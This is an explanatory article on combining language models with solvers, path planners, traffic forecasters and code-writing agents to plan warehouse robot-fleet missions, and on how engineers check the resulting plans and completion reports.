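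Two of the nine problems resemble planning for a robot fleet. In one, three robots with different skills divide up a set of tasks and try to finish as early as possible. Working alone, o1-preview produced an acceptable allocation 94% of the time, though even giving all the tasks to one robot would have counted as acceptable. It found the fastest allocation only 4% of the time, compared with 96% for the framework. In the other problem, robots choose which stations to visit to minimize the total distance they travel. The gap was smaller here, as o1-preview found the optimum in 66% of cases and the framework found it in 72% with GPT-4o and 90% with Claude.

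Another experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers restated a supply-chain problem in full mathematical form for o1-preview, the model's rate of optimal solutions rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%. It still struggled to search through the combinations, so understanding the request was evidently not its main obstacle.

With GPT-4o, the whole process took about 29 seconds per station problem and 62 seconds per task-sharing problem, and each run cost less than ten US cents. That is fast enough for a truck that leaves in half an hour, but far too slow for a picking station that needs a new shelf every six seconds. All these models date from 2024, and a current one would surely do much better alone, so the advantage would probably not be the same size today.

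La Malfa and colleagues more recently compared language models working alone with the same models in a system that includes a planner. In that system, the model writes both PDDL files, the planner tries to solve the problem, and the model uses the error logs to revise the files up to four times. The comparison used four sets of PlanBench tasks, with 50 problems per set and three runs of each. The table gives the success rates.

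| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The solver greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made practically no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. These results don't reliably rank the two models. Without the solver, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on the benchmark, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6%. That strange ordering could reflect the settings or the answer format rather than planning ability.

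The grading is also a weakness. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer in ordinary language, but a validator would have been better. In three gradings of the same answers from GPT-5.4 working alone, the success rate varied by 6.8 points on average and by up to 12. This variation is too small to account for the rise from 28% to nearly 98%, but it makes small differences meaningless.

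Adding a solver can also lower the success rate. On hard Sokoban tasks, in which an agent pushes boxes along a very long corridor, the pipeline raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. Translating a problem into PDDL can introduce errors, and if a model can already solve the problem directly, those errors may outweigh the benefit of the solver's search.

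### Solvers with teams of robots

The test closest to a warehouse is a simulation by Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PIP-LLM*. Their system splits the mission plan into two problems and gives each to a different solver. GPT-4o turns a command such as "There should be 7 product 1 in shelf 3" into a PDDL task file, and a planner works out which products have to move between which shelves. This plan doesn't mention individual robots. An integer-programming tool then picks the robots for each move by solving:

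minimise max<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, then Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, subject to Qx ≥ Y

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if robot i takes part and 0 if it doesn't, and c<sub>i</sub> is the distance it would travel. Q lists what each robot can do, such as how much it can lift, and Y lists what the job needs. The tool first minimizes the longest trip and then reduces the total distance.

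Shi and colleagues ran ten tasks ten times each from different starting positions, in scenes with up to a dozen robots. The system succeeded every time on seven tasks and 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on the other three. Three other methods that used GPT-4o succeeded only on the first task, which required a single simple move. One of these, LaMMA-P, also used PDDL, but it let the language model split up the job first and then planned for each robot separately. To succeed on the other tasks, the solver had to work out how to shuffle products between shelves with limited space, because the language model was bad at this.

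In tests in simulated homes, the full system succeeded 93% of the time on jobs with several objects. Without the hand-written PDDL domain, success fell to 49%. When a language model chose the robots instead of the integer-programming tool, success stayed at 93%, but the average trip grew from 4.3 to 5.3 metres.

The comparison rested on generous assumptions: the software had the position of every robot and product, nothing changed unless a robot changed it, and every action worked. It also covered only ten tasks and used 2024-era models. Current models might complete more of the tasks without help.

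Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller advantage with *FLEET*. In their system, a language model breaks an instruction into tasks and scores how well each robot suits each task. A scheduler then assigns robots and start times using mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising a mixture of yes-or-no choices and quantities. On household tasks for two simulated agents, FLEET had a success rate of 0.59, against 0.57 for SMART-LLM, which leaves all the planning to a language model. FLEET was slightly worse on tasks that had to be done in a certain order, where one would expect a scheduler to help most.

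The scheduler did help when Rivera and colleagues added it to a weaker version of their own system, raising success from 0.28 to 0.39. Adding the language model's scores for robot suitability raised success further, to 0.59. Most of that second gain came from jobs that only certain robots could do, where the scheduler alone had barely helped. An optimiser can't assign the right robot without information about what each robot is good at. In a warehouse, engineers can usually supply that information from a table of equipment, so the model's scores would probably matter less there.

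The system by Su and colleagues applies a more restricted version of the same division to factory work. The model lists the operations, assigns robots to them and orders the steps for each workpiece. When two workpieces need the same machine or robot, a fixed first-in, first-out rule decides which goes first. Engineers can easily inspect the resulting schedule, but it generally won't be the fastest one. The guarantees depend on the particular solver, and some solvers are little more than a sensible queueing rule.

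### A correct answer to the wrong problem

According to MIT News, a solver's answer is right whenever its inputs are. This is broadly true if the solver has enough time, but the difficulty is then in getting the inputs right. If they don't match the warehouse floor, the solver can return a plan that is provably optimal for a different problem.

The closed exit in the running example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model writes a PDDL task file for the pallets and uses the standard map of the building. The part of the file that describes the routes might read:

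```
(:init
  (at r1 west-lane)
  (linked west-lane slot-a4-07)
  (linked slot-a4-07 west-lane)
  (linked slot-a4-07 east-lane)   ; wrong: this exit is closed
  (linked west-lane dock-2)
  (linked east-lane dock-2))
```

PDDL treats any fact not listed in the file as false, so leaving out the link between the slot and the east lane closes the exit. If the model fails to account for the closure, the file will contain an extra line that looks correct.

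Suppose also that the east exit would save two minutes on the way to the dock. With the exit closed, the best plan sends in one robot at a time, and both pallets are aboard by 13:50. With the extra line, the robots can drive through the aisle one minute apart. They reach the dock at 13:38 and 13:39, and both pallets are aboard by 13:48. A solver that minimises the finishing time will choose this plan, and a validator that uses the same file will pass it, because every move follows a link listed in the file.

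On the floor, R1 collects its pallet and reaches the closed exit at about 13:35. If both pallets are in the slot after all, R2 is behind it in an aisle one robot wide, and R1 can't turn back until R2 has left. If staff get the robots moving again by 13:40, the second pallet is on the truck at 13:56, but if they take until 13:45, it misses the truck by a minute. The path planner might have caught the error earlier, but only if it gets its closures from somewhere other than this file.

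A model that writes the plan directly could also fail to account for the closure, but it might still happen to choose the west route. An optimising solver will select the forbidden route whenever it saves time. Hao and colleagues saw this kind of failure in Sokoban, where the generated code correctly marked which squares were adjacent but often failed to mark all other pairs as non-adjacent. The solver then treated distant squares as neighbours, which gave a shorter solution. In a coffee supply problem, a missing constraint between the beans received and the coffee roasted let the solver cut costs by delivering coffee without buying any beans. In the station problem, the model's code sometimes replaced the real distance function with one that always returned 1, so every route between stations looked equally long.

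The integer program in PIP-LLM could mislead a developer in a similar way. Its condition adds up the abilities of all the chosen robots, so two robots that can each lift 500 kg satisfy the requirement for an 800 kg pallet, even if they can't lift it together. Adding abilities this way is correct only if the robots are built to cooperate, and is dangerous otherwise.

Planners expose some mistakes in the files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that missing objects, inconsistent relations and incomplete starting facts can make a problem invalid or unsolvable, which the planner then reports. This holds for errors that remove options. If the file leaves out the link into the aisle, for example, no robot can reach the pallets and the planner finds no plan. An error that adds an option makes the problem easier, so it produces no such warning.

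Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied how often this kind of fault gets through. They accepted a generated file only if it parsed, used the domain's terms correctly, led to a plan that passed a validator, and was judged by a second call to a language model to match the description. They then compared the accepted files with reference files that the system hadn't seen. The checks and the comparison often disagreed substantially. Files passed all the checks but didn't match the reference in their starting state, goal or measure of success, especially when the problem involved time or quantities.

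The main tests used GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, so better models haven't removed the problem. A mismatch isn't always an error, because two files can state the same task differently, and the researchers could test for equivalent meaning in only a few domains. The test problems were also small, averaging roughly ten objects, and a real warehouse file would have many more places for a mistake.

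Checking the solver's objective is as important as checking the map. If the model sets the objective to using as few robots as possible, instead of loading both pallets as early as possible, the solver will send one robot on two trips. The pallets will still reach the truck on time, but with five minutes to spare instead of ten, so nobody would notice the mistake unless something went wrong.

Misspelt names can also cause errors. When Shi and colleagues deliberately misspelt some of their commands, GPT-4o sometimes declared "prodcut3" as a new product or "shelve4" as a new shelf. Checking that every object in the file is declared won't catch this, because the model has declared the misspelt object.

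The best protection against errors is to let the model write as little of the problem as possible. Ordinary code can generate the objects, positions, links and capacities from the state record, and delete the link for each closure on the list. The model then fills in only the goal, choosing pallets and docks from the official names. It can no longer omit the exit or add a nonexistent shelf, though it can still pick the wrong pallet. Engineers have to maintain the code that builds the file, but they would need most of it anyway to check a plan written by the model.

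Asking another language model to review the file is a weaker safeguard. The reviewer in the study by Rosa and colleagues compares the file with the written request. The operator's request doesn't mention the exit, because that information is in the supervisor's closure log, so this comparison would give the reviewer nothing to flag. The reviewer also needs the state record, and even then it may miss the line.

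Photographs could supply facts that the records lack, such as a pallet blocking an aisle. The MIT group has since built VLMFP, a framework that plans from images, but MIT AeroAstro says the researchers still want to find ways to detect and reduce the false details that vision-language models introduce. For now, a closure list that somebody maintains is probably a safer source for the solver than a model's description of a photograph.

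### Matching the design to the job

Many warehouse jobs don't need a generative model. If the same kind of order arrives thousands of times a day, engineers can state the problem once and let a solver or a set of rules handle it. A generative model is useful when the request is new, and the sensible design depends on which part is new. In the two-pallet job, the wording and the goal are new but the robots' abilities and the rules of the floor aren't, so a generative model can state the goal and a solver can plan. If staff want the robots to help clear up after a rack collapse, there may be no suitable formal model of the task, and writing one could take longer than the cleanup.

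Where mistakes would have serious consequences, the better design is one in which something independent of the model can confirm that the plan is acceptable. A solver doesn't meet this requirement if its problem file is badly written. The time limits in the table are rough judgements based on the tests above, and they will loosen as models get faster. Collision-free routes need specialised software, whichever of these designs is used to plan the mission.

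| Design | Novelty of the job | Time available | Need for the best plan | Cost of an error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver or fixed rules, no generative model | Low: the same problem recurs with new data | Milliseconds to seconds | Can be high | Can be high, once engineers have tested the problem statement | Assigning orders to robots all day |
| Model states the goal, solver plans | New request, familiar actions and rules | About a minute | High | Can be high if code supplies the map, stock and limits | Two pallets to dock 2 before 14:00 |
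| Model proposes, checkers return errors | New request with rules that code can test but no suitable solver | Several minutes | Moderate | Moderate to high, but only for faults that a checker covers | Rearranging dock assignments after a late delivery |
| Model writes a program that calls skills | New procedure that robots will repeat | Minutes to write and test, then little | Low to moderate | Moderate, after tests in simulation | Scanning every slot in an aisle and reporting mismatches |
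| Model picks the next skill | Familiar skills, unpredictable surroundings | Seconds per step | Low | Low, with steps that are easy to undo | Searching nearby slots for a missing pallet |
| Model writes the whole plan | High: nobody has formalised the rules | Minutes | Low | Low, or a person reviews the plan first | Drafting a plan to clear up after a rack collapse |

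## Coordinating the movement of a whole fleet

The two-pallet job needs at most three robots, and a planner can keep them apart by making one wait outside aisle 4. If a hundred other robots share the floor, the path planner has to fit these trips around all the others, and keep doing so as robots finish jobs and receive new ones. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) defines this problem as lifelong MAPF. The two collision rules still apply, but the aim is now to maximize throughput. Short routes matter less because a robot that takes the shortest way through a busy junction may slow down many others.

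### Why a hundred robots are harder than three

A fleet of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, which is 3 pairs for three robots and 4,950 for a hundred. The number of possible joint moves grows much faster. If each robot can wait or enter one of four neighbouring cells, three robots have up to 5<sup>3</sup> = 125 joint moves per time step, while a hundred have up to 5<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>70</sup>, which is too many for any program to examine.

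Delays also spread from one robot to others. On the floor that Tang and colleagues modelled, 470 of the 691 free cells lie in corridors one robot wide, and a single cell joins the two halves of the building. A robot needs four time steps to pick up or deliver a load. Three robots waiting behind it would lose 12 steps in total, and if the queue extends out of the aisle, it also delays robots that are only passing.

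Fast planners therefore produce reasonable moves that may not be the best ones. One common method, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), plans one time step at a time and lets robots choose cells in order of priority. If a robot tries to enter a cell that a lower-priority robot occupies, the occupant temporarily inherits the higher priority and must find another cell. If it can't, the first robot tries a different cell. Planners can also steer robots away from jams in advance, for instance by penalizing cells that already lie on other robots' routes. Tang and colleagues started from a planner that builds on PIBT and took 4.8 milliseconds per call to plan for a hundred robots.

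### Language models as route planners

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024), in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could do this job by itself. At each time step, the model received the map and each robot's position, goal and available moves, then chose a move for every robot. An ordinary program checked for collisions and reported any errors to the model. A run failed if the model made five errors in a row on one step, or if the plan took more than three times as many steps as the best one. In a second version, the model wrote the whole plan at once.

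| Map | Robots | Success, step by step | Success, whole plan at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 × 8 cells | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Empty | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Empty | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Empty | 16 | 60% | 0% |
| Rooms, 32 × 32 cells | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Rooms | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| Rooms | 8 | 20% | 0% |
| Maze, 32 × 32 cells | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Each setting had only five scenarios, so each one accounts for 20 percentage points, and it's unclear how the 10% figures arose. The paper's definition of a collision covers only two robots ending up in the same cell. It doesn't mention two robots swapping cells, so some plans counted as successful may have sent robots through each other.

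In 77% of the failed runs, the robots went back and forth in one part of the map, and in nearly all the rest they took very long detours. Illegal moves caused almost none of the failures. The checker could reject collisions, but it could not bring the robots closer to their goals.

Chen and colleagues give three explanations, one of which is limited memory. On large or complex maps, the software had to restart the conversation every seven to ten steps because the text had grown too long, and the model then sent robots back into dead ends they had already tried. Another is that the model had trouble working out where the walls were. With four robots on the room map, it succeeded 80% of the time when it received the map as rows of text symbols, 60% with a list of obstacle coordinates and 20% with a picture.

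The last explanation is weak reasoning about coordination. In one small example, two robots needed to use the same cell. Both could have finished in five steps if one had waited for one step. Instead, the model sent one of them the wrong way, and the job took six.

Speed was another obstacle, since each step took 15–30 seconds, at least 3,000 times as long as a call to the planner that Tang and colleagues used. Planning 50 steps for a thousand robots would also have required 12.5 million tokens, at 250 tokens per robot per step. The paper gives 5 million, apparently by mistake, but either figure was far more than models of the time could accept.

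The memory and reasoning explanations are probably the most outdated, since Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models can write valid plans of more than 1,000 steps. Map reading has improved too. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had to choose one robot's destination by comparing room sizes on an annotated map, and succeeded in 26 and 28 of 30 trials, respectively. In some of the failures, the model mistook a corridor for a room, which would be a serious error in a warehouse made up largely of corridors.

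Newer tests of path finding itself remain small and mostly use weaker models. In *MASTraceBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 157 small problems to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Working alone, it got 69.7% of the robots to their goals within 30 steps. The best arrangement of several copies that criticised one another's plans reached 78.7%, but used 8.5 times as many tokens. These are percentages of robots, so the percentage of problems in which every robot arrived cannot be higher. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) trains a model on problems with two robots and tests it with three to five, on grids of at most about 10 × 10 cells.

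None of these tests used a leading 2026 model to route a fleet. Such a model could probably get two robots through the maze, but getting a hundred through a warehouse within the one-second limit is much harder.

A language model may be more useful for guiding a conventional search algorithm than for planning routes itself. *MMP-A* (2026) reports that several older models, including GPT-4o-mini, produced a valid route for a single robot less than 10% of the time. When the models only suggested where the search algorithm A* should look, every route was valid, because A* built the route and checked each move. The suggestions didn't always save work, however: when GPT-4o-mini had only text input, A* performed 15% more operations with its suggestions than without them.

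Researchers have also trained models specifically for path finding. *Pairwise is Not Enough* (2026) describes MAPF-GPT, which has an architecture like a language model's but learns by imitating routes. Its largest version has 85 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, far fewer than a modern language model has. Its routes are still worse than a good search planner's. On maze maps, their path cost is on average 1.42 times that of the planner LaCAM*, according to *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026).

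### Forecasting traffic with DeepFleet

Amazon's DeepFleet forecasts traffic rather than choosing routes as MAPF-GPT does. *DEEPFLEET* describes each robot at a given moment by its position, heading and goal, and by whether it is carrying anything. The robot can drive forward by some number of locations, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load or unload, or wait. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, given a stretch of warehouse logs, it predicts the robots' next step more accurately. To look further ahead, software applies the predicted step, feeds the result back into the model and repeats.

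A model trained this way learns to imitate the fleet as Amazon's existing software directs it. A good forecast can show where a jam is likely to form, but finding routes that avoid it is a separate problem.

The paper compares four architectures, which differ mainly in how much of the floor each prediction draws on:

- The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its immediate surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots.
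- The robot-floor model combines each robot's recent history with a snapshot of the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a sequence of images in which each location is a pixel.
- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of linked locations and passes information along the links.

The researchers tested the models on seven warehouse floors left out of training, using seven days of data. Each model forecast 60 seconds of fleet movement, which the researchers compared with the actual movement. Five million robot-hours is equivalent to a thousand robots working continuously for about seven months.

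| Model | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 m | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 m | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 m | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 m | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

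Position error is the average distance between the forecast route and the real one, after software aligns their timing to make that distance as small as possible. This alignment reduces the error when a robot takes the right route too early or too late. Even so, the best model was off by almost nine metres, too much for its forecasts to be used to keep robots from colliding. Within the forecasts, fixed rules settle such conflicts. If two robots in the robot-centric model claim the same location, the one that reserved it first moves and the other waits.

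Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way:

congestion delay = (t<sub>total</sub> − t<sub>free</sub>) / t<sub>total</sub>

Here t<sub>total</sub> is the actual travel time, and t<sub>free</sub> is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on a clear floor, the congestion delay is (100 − 80) / 100 = 20%.

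The errors in the last column of the table are relative. If the true delay is 20%, an error of 3.4% means a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%. That is very accurate, but the measure covers only total congestion, so a model could get the total right and still predict congestion in the wrong aisle.

*DEEPFLEET* acknowledges that the models are difficult to compare directly because they differed enormously in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, the small graph-floor model did well for its size, and the image-based model did badly despite having the most parameters. A more serious problem is the lack of a conventional baseline. The table compares the four models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them forecasts better than an ordinary traffic simulator.

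The paper describes congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as applications that Amazon hopes to build on these models. But in July 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate its robots and improve their travel time by 10%. Amazon didn't explain in the announcement how it arrived at the figure. The 60-second forecasts can't establish it, because the models in that test only predicted what the robots did, without influencing it.

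In the worked case, where congestion accounts for 20 seconds of a 100-second trip, better traffic management alone would have to remove half the congestion to cut travel time by 10%. On a floor where congestion takes up only 5% of travel time, a 10% cut would also require shorter routes. *DEEPFLEET* reports how accurately the models forecast congestion delay but not how large the delay was, so outsiders can't judge which case applies.

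Later coverage hasn't added evidence. In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* reported that Amazon says it has already achieved the 10% cut in travel time, but gave no measurements. Amazon could well be right, as it has the data to know. A convincing test would compare similar floors with and without DeepFleet over the same weeks and report how many tasks each completed.

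### Coding agents that rewrite the planner

In Late Autumn, Tang and colleagues used coding agents, language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. The agents repeatedly modified the planner's C++ code and tested each version in simulation. Koenig, a co-author of the 2024 test of GPT-4 Turbo, also worked on this study. Three of its six authors work for Symbotic, which sells warehouse robots. The researchers have not yet run any of the modified code on physical robots.

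The simulated floor had 100 robots, each able to carry two loads, and every episode lasted 400 time steps. A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determined the robots' starting positions and tasks. Agents could test on ten public seeds, but their official scores came from ten hidden ones, and they received only the averages, so they couldn't tune the planner to particular sequences of tasks. Each of the six campaigns had 100 official evaluations. In four campaigns, every idea had to cite a summary from a prepared library of research, and in the other two the agents could take ideas from anywhere.

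| Coding agent's model | Source of ideas | Tasks per time step | Gain | Planner time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | 1.230 | – | 1.8–3.8 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Library | 1.973 | 60% | 21.2 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Any | 1.875 | 52% | 189.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Library | 1.884 | 53% | 11.3 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Any, including the web | 1.758 | 43% | 94.1 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | Library | 1.500 | 22% | 2.9 s |
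| GPT-6.1 Sol | Library | 1.498 | 22% | 342.1 s |

Every final patch beat the original planner on all 20 seeds that no agent had been scored on, so the gains weren't luck. But the table is weak evidence about which model is best, because each combination of model and setting had only one campaign and the agents ran in different software.

A faulty stopping test made the original planner quit after its first solution, so it used less than 1% of the one second it was allowed. Some of the gain therefore came from using the idle computing time, though the campaigns suggest that good rules mattered more. The best patch used 21 seconds per episode, while GPT-6.1 Sol's patch used 342 seconds and gained much less.

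The most instructive rule deals with robots leaving narrow aisles. Suppose R1 has picked up its pallet in aisle 4 and is heading out, while R2 is heading in. If R2 has the higher priority, PIBT makes R1 back up, deeper into the aisle. Three of the four Claude campaigns found this bottleneck, and they added a rule that works as follows:

1. The planner finds every cell with at most two neighbours and groups connected ones into corridors.
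2. When it replans, it looks for robots that are inside a corridor and have a goal outside it. It skips robots that have already reached their goals or are busy loading or unloading.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the priority of each robot it finds.
4. It sorts the robots by their new priorities and runs PIBT as before.

R1 now chooses first. If R2 is in its way, R2 inherits R1's priority and has to back out of the aisle. In one campaign, adding this rule took 45 lines of code and raised throughput from 1.238 to 1.380 tasks per step. The same three campaigns also changed how the planner assigns jobs, penalizing pickup and delivery cells that lie behind an occupied stretch of corridor. Together, the two rules account for 28–67% of the gains in those campaigns. Researchers already knew both ideas, but nobody had applied them to this planner.

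Most of the gains carried over to other conditions. On a different layout, the patches kept 57–91% of their improvement in tasks per step. With 60 robots they kept only 25–43%, as one would expect from rules that relieve congestion. The patches did worst when demand changed. The agents had tuned the planner for equal numbers of inbound and outbound tasks. When 80% of tasks were outbound, the Claude patches gained only 3–10% and both GPT patches lost 6%. Most deliveries then go to eight narrow station lanes, and clearing the storage aisles probably helps less if robots have to queue at the stations anyway. A busy sales season could produce such a mix, so it is one of the conditions to test before installing a patch.

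The score also did not reflect computing time. The two Claude patches from unrestricted campaigns used 53–91 times as much planner time as the original, and GPT-6.1 Sol's used 112 times as much. Most of that last increase came from a single change, which multiplied planner time by 87 and raised throughput by 0.008 tasks per step. The researchers treated any difference below 0.03 as noise, so this change may not have improved throughput. Only 27 of the 102 changes that set a new best score were above that threshold.

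Code review found problems that the throughput score couldn't reveal:

- In one patch, a preliminary search stops after 880 milliseconds, and the main search then starts with a fresh one-second limit. A call could therefore take almost 1.9 seconds, although the limit held in the tests.
- Another change picks the best of several simulated moves but then draws new random numbers to break ties, so the robots may carry out a different move from the one it picked.
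- Some formulas assume loading times and a carrying capacity that match this site.
- In the highest-scoring patch, 26% of the added lines were dead code, which has no effect when the program runs.

The researchers did this review with help from a language model and checked the main findings against the code themselves. The typical improvement changed 27 lines, which made the review easier, but a final patch could still add more than 2,000.

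In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) used coding agents in much the same way, with people steering the search. Four of the ten authors work for KNAPP, a warehouse automation company. In a simulation of one KNAPP warehouse with 65 robots, the new planner completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for the company's own tuned software, a gain of 58.9%. It also outperformed KNAPP's software on five other floors, but those results are weak evidence because KNAPP hadn't tuned its software for them. On a competition map, the agents' planner beat the best existing entry by 7–11% with 100 to 700 robots and by 35% with 800. The 800-robot test used a map with 819 open cells, which is far more crowded than a practical warehouse would be.

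The planner for the KNAPP floors has a stronger safeguard than the patches in Late Autumn. One part of the program proposes moves, and another allows a move only if the space the robot sweeps through is clear of every other robot, moving or standing, and all the robots could still get back to a set of safe positions afterwards. If the oldest job has waited too long, the program stops normal traffic, brings the robots to those positions and shuffles them like a sliding puzzle until the delayed robot gets through.

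Eder and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the robots never collide and every job that nobody cancels or replaces finishes in finite time. This guarantee is valuable, but it sets no deadline, so a job could still finish after its truck has left. An early version that met the guarantee moved the robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. The final code works far better, but its rules are so entangled that the researchers consider it hard for developers to audit or modify. Engineers can still rely on the proof without understanding every rule for proposing moves, as long as the code that approves the moves matches the proof.

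### What engineers can verify

The uses of generative models for fleet movement differ in what engineers can verify before any robot moves.

| Role of the model | What engineers can verify beforehand | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses each move | Whether the next move is legal | Whether the robots will arrive, and whether the next answer will come in time |
| Trained model forecasts traffic | Accuracy on past days and unfamiliar floors | Whether acting on the forecasts makes the fleet faster |
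| Coding agent rewrites the planner | The code, its speed, and its throughput in simulation | Throughput on the real floor, or under demand that nobody simulated |

A collision check works in all three cases, as long as an ordinary program can reject any move before a robot makes it. The check can't keep traffic flowing, because a fleet at a complete standstill also passes it. To judge whether traffic will keep flowing, engineers need evidence of how the planner behaves over thousands of steps. Rewritten code is the easiest to test this way, because the same program that ran in the simulator can run on the warehouse floor.

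The computer also has to be comparable. Several of the patches in Late Autumn spend most of their one-second limit searching, so on a slower or busier machine they would examine fewer options and might lose part of their gain.

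## Checking a plan and its completion report

Robots can follow collision-free routes all day and still carry the wrong pallets. Software therefore has to check the mission plan before the robots start, and check any report of success after they finish. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, separate four questions:

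- Format: does the plan use only permitted actions, with the right fields filled in?
- Meaning: do the assignments and destinations match what the operator asked for?
- Feasibility: can the robots physically carry out the plan in the space they have?
- Result: did the requested events happen?

### Four checks on the two-pallet job

A well-formed plan for the two pallets might look like this:

```
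[
  {"robot": "R1", "action": "carry", "pallet": "P-201",
   "from": "A4-07", "exit": "west", "to": "dock-2"},
  {"robot": "R2", "action": "carry", "pallet": "P-202",
   "from": "A4-07", "exit": "west", "to": "dock-2",
   "enter_after": "R1 leaves aisle 4"}
]
```

Small changes to the plan, or to the warehouse, make it fail at different points.

| Situation | Format | Meaning | Feasibility | Result |
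|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2's step has no "pallet" field | Fail | – | – | – |
| R2's step names P-203 | Pass | Fail | – | – |
| R1 leaves by the closed east exit | Pass | Pass | Fail | – |
| The plan is as above, but P-202 isn't in the slot | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the last case, the feasibility check relies on the stock record, so nobody finds out the record is wrong until R2 reaches the slot.

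A later check may miss an error that an earlier one would have caught. If nobody compares the plan with the request, the robots can carry the wrong pallet, P-203, to the dock, and a sensor that only counts pallets will still count the expected two.

### The Innopolis University study

Tuzov and colleagues, at Innopolis University in Russia, built a system in which a language model turns an operator's command into a typed plan, which uses a few permitted action types with fixed fields. The permitted actions are moving a set of robots to a set of goals, assembling a formation, disbanding it, and doing nothing with a stated reason. The model can arrange these actions in sequence or in parallel. A conventional MAPF planner then finds the routes. The researchers tested the system with twenty simulated robots on a map of about 67 by 38 metres.

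They also ran an offline test of 44 cases, in which no robots moved. Each model attempted every case five times, giving 220 responses per configuration. A program checked the format of each response and whether it met some of the requirements in the command. In some configurations, the request to the model included a schema, a formal description of the permitted format.

| Model | Where it ran | Passed without schema | Passed with schema |
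|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Local computer | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Local computer | 71.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Local computer | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Local computer | 78.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Local computer | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hosted service | 90.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted service | 89.5% | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Hosted service | 91.4% | 88.6% |
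| Qwen3.5-397B | Hosted service | 93.2% | 95.0% |

Without a schema, the five local configurations passed 70.0–87.3% of the time. Of their 259 failures, 82 involved formation details and 81 involved the plan's structure, while only one was attributed to a wrong robot identifier. Adding a schema slightly improved some models' pass rates but sharply lowered Qwen3.5-9B's. The paper doesn't explain why, and the configurations differed in several ways, so developers should test a schema with their own model and server before relying on it.

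These pass rates aren't mission success rates, because a plan could pass two of the cases and still send every robot to the wrong place. In one, the program checked that the plan named the right robots and gave them the right number of distinct goals, but it didn't compare those goals with the coordinates in the command. In the other, it counted the steps but didn't check that the robots would go where the operator wanted.

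In the simulation, the robots had either five or nine tasks, which involved visiting places and carrying goods between them. The study reports 18 runs, 13 planned by a language model and five by a fixed script. The robots completed every task in all 18, but two of the five original runs with the largest model had stalled after four of their five tasks, and the researchers changed the software and replaced those runs with two successful ones. They disclose this and don't claim the series measures a completion rate.

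The saved plans and logs show that in three of the 13 language-model runs, the plan assigned one robot to collect and deliver the goods and sent another to the same pickup. Both assignments had the correct format. In two more runs, a software rule had already removed a duplicate. The robots completed all their tasks in the three runs where the duplicate remained, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the plan was sound. In aisle 4, the extra robot could have trapped R1.

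Another fault arose when an operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind another. The model's first plan correctly placed three robots 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When the operator repeated the request later in the session, the model placed them beside the leader instead, in a line 4.5 metres wide. This plan passed the format check, the robots held the line steadily, and the software reported a stable formation. The mistake had a visible effect only when the formation had to move and the path planner couldn't find a wide enough route, so it might have gone unnoticed in an open hall.

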